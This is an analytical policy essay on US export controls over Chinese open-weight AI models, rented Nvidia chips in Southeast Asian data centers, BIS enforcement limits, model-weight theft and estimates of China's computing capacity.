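On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. They concluded that these models were already widely used because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best models. They also concluded that the United States had no open alternative that could compete on price and performance.

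According to details of the investigation in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take six months.

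Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so their use of Chinese models is hard to measure from spending, and there is little for export controls to restrict. Zhipu (now Z.ai) is on the Entity List, but that does not stop Americans from downloading the models it releases for free.

The chairmen worry about dependence as well as security. In the foreword to their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to help remove. Some new Chinese licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. The comparison to Huawei is imperfect, however. Airbnb, for example, has its own copy of Qwen and can keep running it even if Alibaba releases nothing more, although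 the copy would gradually fall behind newer models. Any hidden flaw would also stay in that copy until someone found it.

The committees' most serious evidence concerns hacking. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits without human help, about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The committees say that removing an open model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

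Most of the 12 recommendations described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) are not export controls. They include an American open-weight initiative, a record of the AI components in each product, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Congress was already considering a related bill in September that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

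### What a restriction on American releases would achieve

An attacker who wants an open model for hacking will choose the best one available, wherever it comes from. If the best one is Zhipu's, requiring licenses for weaker American models won't limit what the attacker can do. The requirement would help only if an American developer was about to release a model more dangerous than any foreign open model, and only until a foreign developer caught up.

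Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how long that might be. If Anthropic had wanted to publish its weights in April 2026 and the government had stopped it, attackers would have had to wait about five months for an open model of similar hacking ability. That delay would help if software companies used it to fix flaws. But Anthropic kept the model closed without an export control, as American developers generally do with their most dangerous models.

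The argument for restriction is stronger if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, as the committees believe. Open weights would give Chinese developers much more than distillation does, because they could copy and modify the whole model. This argument is hard to reconcile with the committees' proposal for an American open-weight initiative. Alibaba could also use any openly released American model good enough to replace Qwen at Airbnb. If the model only matched Qwen, though, American companies would gain a domestic supplier without helping Alibaba much.

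Restricting American open models would help their Chinese competitors. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, and developers have built more than 200,000 models from Qwen. The article predicts that limits on American releases would push universities, start-ups and foreign governments further toward Chinese models without slowing China. Download counts exaggerate real use, since one programmer may download a model repeatedly without building anything with it. But the direction of the shift is hard to dispute, because developers who cannot get an American open model can use a good Chinese one.

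A license requirement could avoid most of this harm if it applied only to American models with dangerous abilities beyond those of the best foreign open model. The 2025 rule used a similar comparison to exempt weaker closed models. BIS would need to test both models reliably and lift the restriction whenever a foreign release made it pointless. Evidence from 2026 suggests that could happen within months.

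If Beijing stopped letting Chinese developers openly release their strongest models, American developers might again produce the most capable open models, and a US restriction would then have far more effect on what attackers could download. Beijing has reasons to keep allowing these releases. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes open weights as part of a national strategy that hedges against American limits on computing. Even so, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing let Moonshot release a model as capable as K3.

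## Enforcing controls on rented chips and copied files abroad

BIS can now require a license from a data center in Malaysia that serves a large Chinese tenant, but it first has to learn about the tenant. Several rentals that became public in 2025 and 2026 show fairly well how these deals work and how much of them BIS can see.

### Three rentals in Southeast Asia

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a California server builder, according to *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, a Tom's Hardware article that retells a Wall Street Journal investigation. Aivres sold 32 racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. According to the Journal's sources, Aivres had also found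 INF Tech as a customer for Indosat, which bought the racks only after INF Tech signed a contract. The racks were in Jakarta by October 2025.

The Nvidia chips stayed in Jakarta, although PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* describes them as having reached China. The deal was probably legal because BIS did not require a license for Indonesia at the time, INF Tech was not on the Entity List, and renting out the chips was a service. INF Tech said it did no military research.

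BIS could have licensed the deal under the AI Diffusion Rule, although Tom's Hardware writes that the rule would have prevented it. The racks have a combined TPP of about 92 million, roughly 12 percent of what the rule would have allowed Indonesia through 2027. But somebody would have had to apply for the license, and BIS could have asked who the customer was.

On March 12, 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, was working on a much larger arrangement with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to deploy roughly 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani was then operating about $100 million worth. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, Aolani would own and run the cluster, and Aivres would again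 supply the servers. Nvidia said the arrangement was legal as long as the cluster complied with US export controls.

The full cluster may never have been built as planned. Aolani announced in September that 22,000 more chips, due in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, would bring its total to over 48,000 (LiveNews.co.nz's *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia* (2026)). The rest of that total is about 26,000 chips, fewer than ByteDance alone was supposed to use. Alternatively, Aolani may count its chips differently from the Journal's sources.

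The facts about Alibaba's chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia, are less clear. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips there on Alibaba's behalf. Speedmatrix is a subsidiary of Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, and the building belonged to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate.

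The legal position depends on who owned the chips. If Speedmatrix owned them and rented them to Alibaba, it was selling a service, as Indosat did. If an Alibaba subsidiary bought them, the seller should have had a license, because BIS says it has required one for such sales since November 2023.

In late November 2026, BIS put seven companies on the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny points out in *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. According to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026), Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will fight the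 listing.

### Finding the customer and its parent

The largest rentals should be the easiest to catch under section 744.24, the November 2026 data center rule. Indosat and Aolani were each buying chips for a particular tenant, so they knew who their main customers were. Few companies would spend $2.5 billion on a cluster without knowing who would pay for it. A supplier also has good reason to ask questions when a company with $100 million of hardware orders 25 times that amount.

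A tenant that wants 1,000 H100s from a data center's existing stock is harder to identify. The operator's contract may be with a newly registered Singapore company owned by another company elsewhere, and company registers often list only the immediate owner. A Chinese parent might also move its headquarters to Singapore, and BIS would then have to decide whether the move was real.

BIS has trouble with corporate identities too. It listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry said the company was not a Malaysian entity and neither operated data centers there nor rented space in them. Tan describes it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. BIS may have had a Malaysian address for it, but a data center operator checking the list would have to resolve the discrepancy.

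Even a company that works closely with its customers can fail to learn who is behind an order. In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP describes how TSMC made nearly three million pieces of AI chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which passed them to Huawei. A cloud provider usually knows less about what its customers are doing than TSMC did, since TSMC had the designs in its own factory.

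#### Resellers

A cloud company might sell computing time to a distributor in Singapore, which sells it to a software firm, which serves a laboratory in Shanghai. Each seller may know only the next buyer. The distributor is in the best position to know about the laboratory but has the least reason to disclose it. Section 744.24 covers indirect access, but only if the supplier knows about the Chinese user or is aware of a high probability that there is one.

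Nvidia fills part of this gap through its contracts. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer. The cap limits a partner's dependence on China, which is a different aim from BIS's. A partner with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and stay within the cap, although section 744.24 requires a license above 757.

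#### The customer-identification proposal of 2024

The Commerce Department tried to create a general duty to check cloud customers before it had any rule on Chinese tenants. On January 29, 2024, it proposed that US companies renting out computing infrastructure verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal would have required them to:

- collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and identify the people who ultimately owned or controlled it;
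- make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same;
- report to Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

The proposal would also have let Commerce restrict or ban accounts belonging to particular people or countries. Commerce based it on the President's emergency powers under IEEPA, so it did not need to show that anyone had exported an item.

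The comment period closed in April 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement on January 20, 2025. He left in place the order behind the identity checks, which he had signed in January 2021. FDD Action was still calling for customer checks in June 2026.

The proposal would have been useful for chips in Virginia, which section 744.24 appears not to cover. It would have done little about the three rentals in Southeast Asia, because Indosat, Aolani and Speedmatrix are foreign companies renting out chips at foreign sites. These companies would have had to check their customers only if they resold an American company's service.

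### Measuring and reporting what the customer uses

Once a provider knows that a customer is Chinese, it can apply the threshold fairly easily, because the contract should state how many chips of each type the customer gets. The provider does not have to monitor the customer's programs unless it relies on the exception for recommender systems, so the rule is much easier to apply than one based on the model's size or abilities.

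Cloud capacity is harder to measure when customers rent by the hour. A Chinese company might use 300 chips on Monday and 1,100 on Thursday, and several accounts might belong to the same parent. The provider's billing system should show how many chips each account used, but someone has to link the accounts to find the parent's total.

BIS sees these records mainly when a company applies for a license or reports under a license's conditions. It can demand records from companies in the United States, and the monthly reports on chips sent to American-owned data centers in the five higher-risk countries will give it some information. Teoh reports that Malaysian law does not require a data center to disclose its end users. If a Malaysian operator neither applies for a license nor answers BIS's letters, BIS would have to learn about the tenant from a supplier, a competitor, an employee or a journalist.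 The Wall Street Journal found both the INF Tech and ByteDance deals.

### What an inspector could find

BIS officers visit foreign companies to check that exported goods are where they should be and that the stated buyer is using them, but they need the host government's cooperation. In China, getting permission for a visit can take weeks or months, and Chinese security personnel escort the officers, according to a congressional letter quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Inspecting sites in Southeast Asia is easier. In June 2025, American and Singaporean officials inspected a site together as part of the Megaspeed investigation and interviewed the company's then chief executive.

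An officer who found every chip in place at the Johor data center would have good evidence that nobody had smuggled those chips to China, but might still not know who was using them, because that information is in contracts, payment records and access logs. A remote tenant can also stop work before a scheduled visit and resume the next day.

Visits can fail to establish even where the hardware is. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with a $2.5 billion scheme to divert Nvidia-powered servers to China. The prosecutors allege that the defendants used dummy servers and false documents to deceive compliance auditors.

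#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills in the December negotiations over the defense bill, is meant to help locate chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be hardware, software or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site.

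One option is to check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. A trusted computer in Singapore sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signature prevents another machine from answering in the chip's place. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. A chip in Johor could reply in one or two. A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one might only mean the network is busy.

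The table's last column assumes that the bill becomes law at the end of December 2026 and that Commerce uses all the time it is allowed.

| Step in the March 2026 text | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a basic security mechanism | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Commerce issues a rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
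| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | Two years after enactment | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | Two years after it completes the assessment | December 2030 |

The original May 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the basic mechanism and the reporting rule. Rehman suspects that industry pressure led to the longer deadlines, and objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so operators could move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. That objection is stronger for loose servers than for Nvidia's largest racks, which are hard to move because they weigh more than a ton and need liquid cooling.

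The mechanism locates a chip but does not identify the person using it, which is its main limit for rented computing. If ByteDance logs in to a cluster in Malaysia from Beijing, the mechanism will correctly locate the chips in Malaysia. The requirement takes effect when somebody exports or transfers a chip, so it might not cover chips already installed abroad that stay where they are.

The bill would still help indirectly. BIS could send its few inspectors to sites where the checks failed and, at other sites, spend more of its time on customer records. An optional provision would let Commerce keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. This could be the bill's most valuable part for controlling remote access if the record included a data center's large tenants as well as the data center itself.

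### BIS's resources and penalties

BIS is a small agency. Congress gave it $191 million in each of fiscal years 2024 and 2025 and raised that to about $235 million for fiscal 2026, which is less than a tenth of the reported cost of ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia. The agency had fewer than 600 employees in 2024, who also handled license applications and controls on goods ranging from machine tools to oilfield equipment.

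About a dozen BIS officers worked abroad, and in 2023 one officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia. Malaysia alone had 55 operating data centers in November 2026. Even if BIS has since added several officers to the region, it cannot regularly inspect every site. The November rule also gave it a large new group of companies to watch.

BIS's work on the Entity List had also slowed. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, former National Security Council official Feith (2026) said that additions in 2026 were on course to be the fewest in a decade. He also cited an independent estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The range is wide, but if even the low figure is right, BIS missed a great deal of hardware, and hardware is easier to trace than remote logins.

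BIS has imposed some large penalties. Seagate agreed in April 2023 to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties for supplying chip design tools to a Chinese military university through front companies. Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over chipmaking equipment that went to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. All three companies have large American businesses that the government could reach, and none of the cases involved renting out chips.

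The limits on civil penalties are looser than the House Select Committee on the CCP suggests when it argues that companies neglect their checks because of "tight statutory caps". In 2025, the maximum was about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher, so an unlicensed sale of $2.5 billion in servers could in theory cost the seller $5 billion. The maximum for renting out chips is less certain, because BIS could value the transaction at the price of the chips or at a few months' rent. The committee's claim that criminal violations are hard to prove is stronger, because a prosecutor would have to show that a data center operator willfully broke the rules, and the operator could say that its tenant had lied.

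### Reaching foreign companies

BIS claims jurisdiction over Aolani's chips because they are US items, even though Aolani is not a US company. But that does not let American agents search an office or seize servers in Kuala Lumpur. They would need help from Malaysia, which would act under its own law. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and renting computing power to a Chinese company is an ordinary business in Malaysia.

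BIS's practical power over foreign operators comes from what they want from the United States. Aolani plans to expand from about 80 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia to as much as 580 by 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). It can't use Nvidia's chips for that expansion if BIS cuts off its supply. A company set up to serve one tenant has much less to lose from a cutoff if it already has its chips.

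Banks add to the pressure. An executive at a Malaysian investment bank told Teoh that once the United States opens an investigation into a company, "no lender will touch you". The threat of losing access to loans works quickly and requires almost no BIS resources, but it can also hurt a company that has done nothing wrong.

#### Conflicts with contracts and local law

Suppose a Malaysian operator has a five-year lease with a Chinese company and fails to get a license by February 17, 2027. BIS expects the operator to stop the service, but the customer may sue in Malaysia for breach of contract. The operator would have a good defense if the lease allowed it to end service when US export rules required this. Without such a clause, it might struggle to persuade a local court that an American regulation excused the breach.

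The customer might also sue in China. The country's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law bars organizations from carrying out or assisting foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and it lets companies harmed by a violation sue in Chinese courts. An operator with no assets in China could probably ignore the judgment, but one that belongs to a conglomerate with Chinese factories could not. Privacy and confidentiality rules may also limit what an operator can tell BIS about its customers, though this conflict is milder.

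### How Malaysia, Singapore and other governments have reacted

Malaysia's position shifted quickly in November 2026 as the Megaspeed case attracted attention. On November 10, the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because Malaysia had received no credible evidence or formal request from a foreign authority. He then said the government was considering a law that would let it monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). On November 13, the ministry stressed that it had not cleared the company, and it was checking with customs whether anyone had reexported chips brought into Malaysia.

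After BIS published the remote access rule, Johari said operators should comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia planned to notify all 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). It also asked the United States to clarify the licensing rules and how they applied to services for third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026)). These questions were sensible because Malaysian companies had been told for years that such services needed no license.

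Malaysia responded more firmly to the Entity List additions. Tan reports that its investment authority will advise every data center operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed companies. This goes further than the Entity List, which does not generally prohibit a company from providing electricity and floor space. But it is only advice, and Malaysia has not promised to stop its data centers from serving Chinese customers in general.

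Malaysian law mainly covers chips leaving the country. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to send American AI chips out of Malaysia, though they need no license to import them. The permit helps against smuggling but doesn't apply to people who use the chips remotely.

Singapore has prosecuted people over false statements about where servers were going. In February 2025, it charged three people after police raids connected with Nvidia-powered servers, in a case where the supposed end user was a shell company. But on November 12, 2026, Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts during their 2025 investigation of companies including Megaspeed, according to Teoh. The complaint deserves some weight because American officials had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked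 Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), and such records could have helped Singapore trace the chips. The US government has to give foreign police usable evidence if it needs them to enforce its rules.

Indonesia's telecommunications industry has treated Chinese tenants as ordinary customers. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, told the Wall Street Journal that any foreign customer, American or Chinese, had to meet the same regulations. He said this before the new rule made the nationality of a customer's parent company decisive.

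The United States has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. Stan reports that Commerce said it would watch for such countries and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or Entity List additions. Malaysia has a strong reason to cooperate, because its data center industry needs American chips. But it also wants Chinese investment, so it may prefer to act against companies that BIS has named rather than search for others itself.

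In 2025, BIS automatically extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies that were at least half owned by a listed company. The Trump administration shelved this Affiliates Rule after Beijing threatened retaliation, according to Feith, so a listed company could again buy through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. The rule would have missed some cases anyway, such as Aivres, whose parent is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese company that BIS listed in 2023.

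### Why copied weights are harder to control

A data center has an address, an electricity bill and thousands of chips that somebody had to import. A file of model weights has none of these. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte. Over a connection that carries a billion bits per second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours:

(8 × 10^12 bits) ÷ (10^9 bits per second) = 8,000 seconds

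Running the model takes few chips compared with training it. Eight H200s have a combined 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold the file and a little working data. Eight chips are far below the threshold in section 744.24, so a rule aimed at large clusters would probably not cover someone running a stolen model for a small group of users. Serving millions of people would still take thousands of chips.

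#### Leaks and insiders

Weights have leaked even when developers tried to limit who received them. In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. Mistral recognized the model as its own but did not get the file back.

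The company's own staff can be a greater danger than outside hackers, because some of them need access to do their jobs. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. Prosecutors said he began copying them in May 2022, and Google discovered the theft only in late 2023. The files described hardware and software and were not model weights, but an employee with access to weights could take them in a similar way.

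#### Security before the leak

A license requirement affects a developer that wants to send its model weights abroad, but it does not stop someone from stealing them. Criminal law may deter some thieves, and sanctions may make it harder for a foreign company to sell a product built on a stolen model. Neither can remove every copy, and a laboratory that uses a stolen model only internally might never attract attention.

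Control therefore depends mostly on the developer's security before the theft. A developer can encrypt the weights when they are not in use, limit how many employees can access them, and require two people to approve any copy. It can also limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. If the limit in the example were 10 million bits per second, copying the file would take more than nine days, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025. Developers can set them because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, although a service with millions of users still sends out a lot of data.

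The security standards in BIS's rescinded 2025 rule applied only to weights sent abroad, so they would not have required better security at a laboratory in San Francisco. Congress or another agency could require that directly, which would probably do more to keep weights out of China than a new entry on the control list.

Copying also weakens enforcement of controls on rented chips. When a Chinese company finishes training a model in Malaysia, it can send the file home the same day. If BIS discovers the lease later, it can stop the next training run but can't recover the finished model. American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and put the company on the Entity List in November 2026. That left enough time for a tenant to complete several three-month training runs.

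## What cutting off rented computing would achieve and cost

Controls that BIS can only partly enforce may still be worthwhile if Chinese companies depend on rented chips and cannot easily replace them. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows exactly how many chips Chinese companies rent. The four largest American providers would not tell ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, what share of their computing serves Chinese customers.

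### How much computing China has, and how much it rents

Researchers usually count chips in "H100-equivalents", dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit calculations by that of Nvidia's H100. The unit leaves out memory, which can matter as much as speed when a company runs a trained model.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute by adding up the chips Chinese companies get through every channel. The estimate predates the November 2026 rule on overseas data centers.

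| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

On these figures, Chinese companies rent more than a third of the computing they use, though the rental figure is the least certain. ChinaTalk gave each known overseas project a range of possible sizes, based on tender documents and news reports, and ran a simulation that drew values at random from those ranges. The biggest unknown was a ByteDance cluster in Johor that involves the American company Oracle. The simulation also multiplied the result by a guessed factor to allow for undiscovered deals.

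A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, starts from the work the chips do. It estimates that running finished models in China takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. Deployed chips are idle nearly half the time, so China needs about 431,000 for this work, plus 128,000 for training. The article divides the sum by 20 percent, a guess at the share of all China's chips in use at a given moment, which also gives 2.8 million.

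The match between the two totals depends on the 20 percent figure. Using 10 percent gives 5.6 million, and using 30 percent gives 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice, because the sum it divides already includes idle chips. Dividing only the chips in use (237,000, plus an average of about 34,000 for training) by 20 percent gives roughly 1.4 million.

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated upper and lower limits on rentals alone. She started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that do not run clouds, and the computing set aside for leading American AI developers. That left about 9 million available to rent, the most that Chinese companies could be renting. Journalists had reported deals totaling about 670,000, and King thinks the true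 figure is probably close to that.

King's lower limit and ChinaTalk's estimate both rely heavily on the same kind of news reports, so they are not independent. The best available estimate is still between 600,000 and 1.8 million. Even King's 670,000 would add more than 60 percent to the computing that Chinese companies own.

Smuggling also affects the comparison. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, well above ChinaTalk's figure. Some published totals for China, including those in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, omit both smuggled and rented chips, so they understate what Chinese companies can use.

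#### What the rented chips are good for

Chinese companies can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the traffic that has to be fast during training passes between chips in the same building. Once the training data has arrived, a short delay between Shanghai and Johor makes little difference. Noah Tan writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

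Tan also mentions an exaggerated argument that individual rentals are too small to matter. It holds that the 2,300 Blackwell chips INF Tech used in Indonesia could fine-tune a leading model but were "orders of magnitude" too few to train one. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, those chips equal 5,750 H100s. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. INF Tech's cluster could have done that in under three weeks. The best models of 2026 may need more computing than V3, which dates from late 2024, but not a hundred times more than such a cluster could provide in a few months.

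### What Chinese laboratories expect

Moonshot AI usually releases a major model about every six months. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed people quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times.

Z.ai had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but had not done so by November 26, according to the same report. One unnamed person blamed the delay partly on American companies' improving defenses against distillation, and said the new limits on computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai did not respond to Reuters. It released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week, and said a new design let the model match others three or four times its size.

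If Moonshot went from releasing a model every six months to releasing one every year, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. The company would fall only three months further behind its American rivals, provided that each new model was as close to theirs on release day as before. Moonshot would probably not manage that with fewer chips for experiments. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag for Chinese models at up to nine months.

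Moonshot's forecast also assumes a complete cutoff, but section 744.24 lets BIS approve large leases and lets a data center provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a license. Training V3 on 757 H100s would take about five months, or nearly eight if DeepSeek understated the computing it used by a third, as ChinaTalk suspects. A laboratory could train a model that way, but it would have few chips left for trying out ideas.

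Larger companies might cope with losing rented computing by reassigning chips they already have. ChinaTalk estimates that training occupies only 128,000 H100-equivalents in China, while legal and smuggled foreign chips in the country total about 900,000. Alibaba could move some of its Nvidia chips to training and serve customers with Chinese chips instead. But the training estimate is based on V3, and newer models may need far more. Small laboratories may also have few chips of their own to move.

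Better-attested evidence supports the anonymous reports. Feith noted in his Senate testimony that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their main constraint. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a visit to Moonshot and other companies, also concludes that shortages are holding Chinese AI back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing as China's whole AI industry.

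Chinese companies acted as if rented computing mattered. Three unnamed people told Reuters that the companies were trying in early November, before BIS published its rule, to secure Nvidia capacity abroad in case Washington restricted it (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026).

### Whether Huawei could replace the rented chips

Nvidia argues that broad access to American computing keeps foreign developers within the American "ecosystem", according to Tan. Developers write software to suit the chips they use, so a company that trains on Nvidia's chips has a reason to stay with them. Chinese customers who lose access might switch to Huawei, and the extra business could help Huawei improve.

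Supporters of controls reply that Huawei cannot make enough chips. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. At about 2.5 H100s per B300, Huawei's output would be 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, replacing all the computing that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent would take Huawei's entire output for two and a half to seven years. Other Chinese chipmakers would help, but ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of Chinese-made computing to date.

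The gap may also widen. On its research page *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese chips will take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end market in 2026. That share is compatible with a shortage, because Nvidia has sold little in China and Chinese suppliers can therefore have most of the market without meeting their customers' demand.

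Switching to a cloud company outside the United States would not help much either. Section 744.24 covers American chips in any foreign data center, so the new provider would need Chinese chips, and Tan reports that Chinese providers have very few to spare for export. He is more concerned that data center operators, such as those in Malaysia, may prefer Chinese chips once they are available if using American ones means investigating every customer. That would take years, but data centers also last for years, and Southeast Asia's market for leasing space to other companies' servers is growing much faster than the rest of the world's.

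Feith denies that export controls drive China's effort to make its own chips. China came to lead in solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls, and its campaign for self-reliance began before the chip restrictions. He is right that selling China more chips would not end the campaign. But his examples also show that Chinese industry can catch up when the government backs it for long enough, so they give little reason to expect Huawei to stay behind. His case depends more on the separate controls on chipmaking equipment.

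*Beyond Chips*, an overview by the center-right think tank American Action Forum, compares the current controls to those on the Soviet bloc, which delayed the bloc's access to technology but didn't prevent it. It advises Congress to treat export controls as a way to slow China down. A delay of a few months has some value if American developers use it to improve their security or their models, but little if Chinese companies use it to become independent of American chips.

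### Dependence, visibility and leverage

Renting chips to Chinese developers gives the United States leverage that selling them does not. A cloud provider can end a rental, but a developer that owns its chips can keep using them whatever Washington decides.

Chinese companies' reliance on rented chips gives Washington leverage only if it is prepared to cut them off. Tan describes a case for waiting. A sudden cutoff would do the most damage if China's AI became much more threatening, but Washington can do it only once, and an early cutoff would give Chinese companies time to adapt. Supporters of controls answer that models trained on rented chips stay in China after the lease ends, so waiting also benefits China.

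Renting computing to Chinese developers might also let the United States see what they are doing. Cloud companies generally say they do not watch their customers' work, but they could. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can collect information about foreigners abroad from American providers. How much it learns this way is not public.

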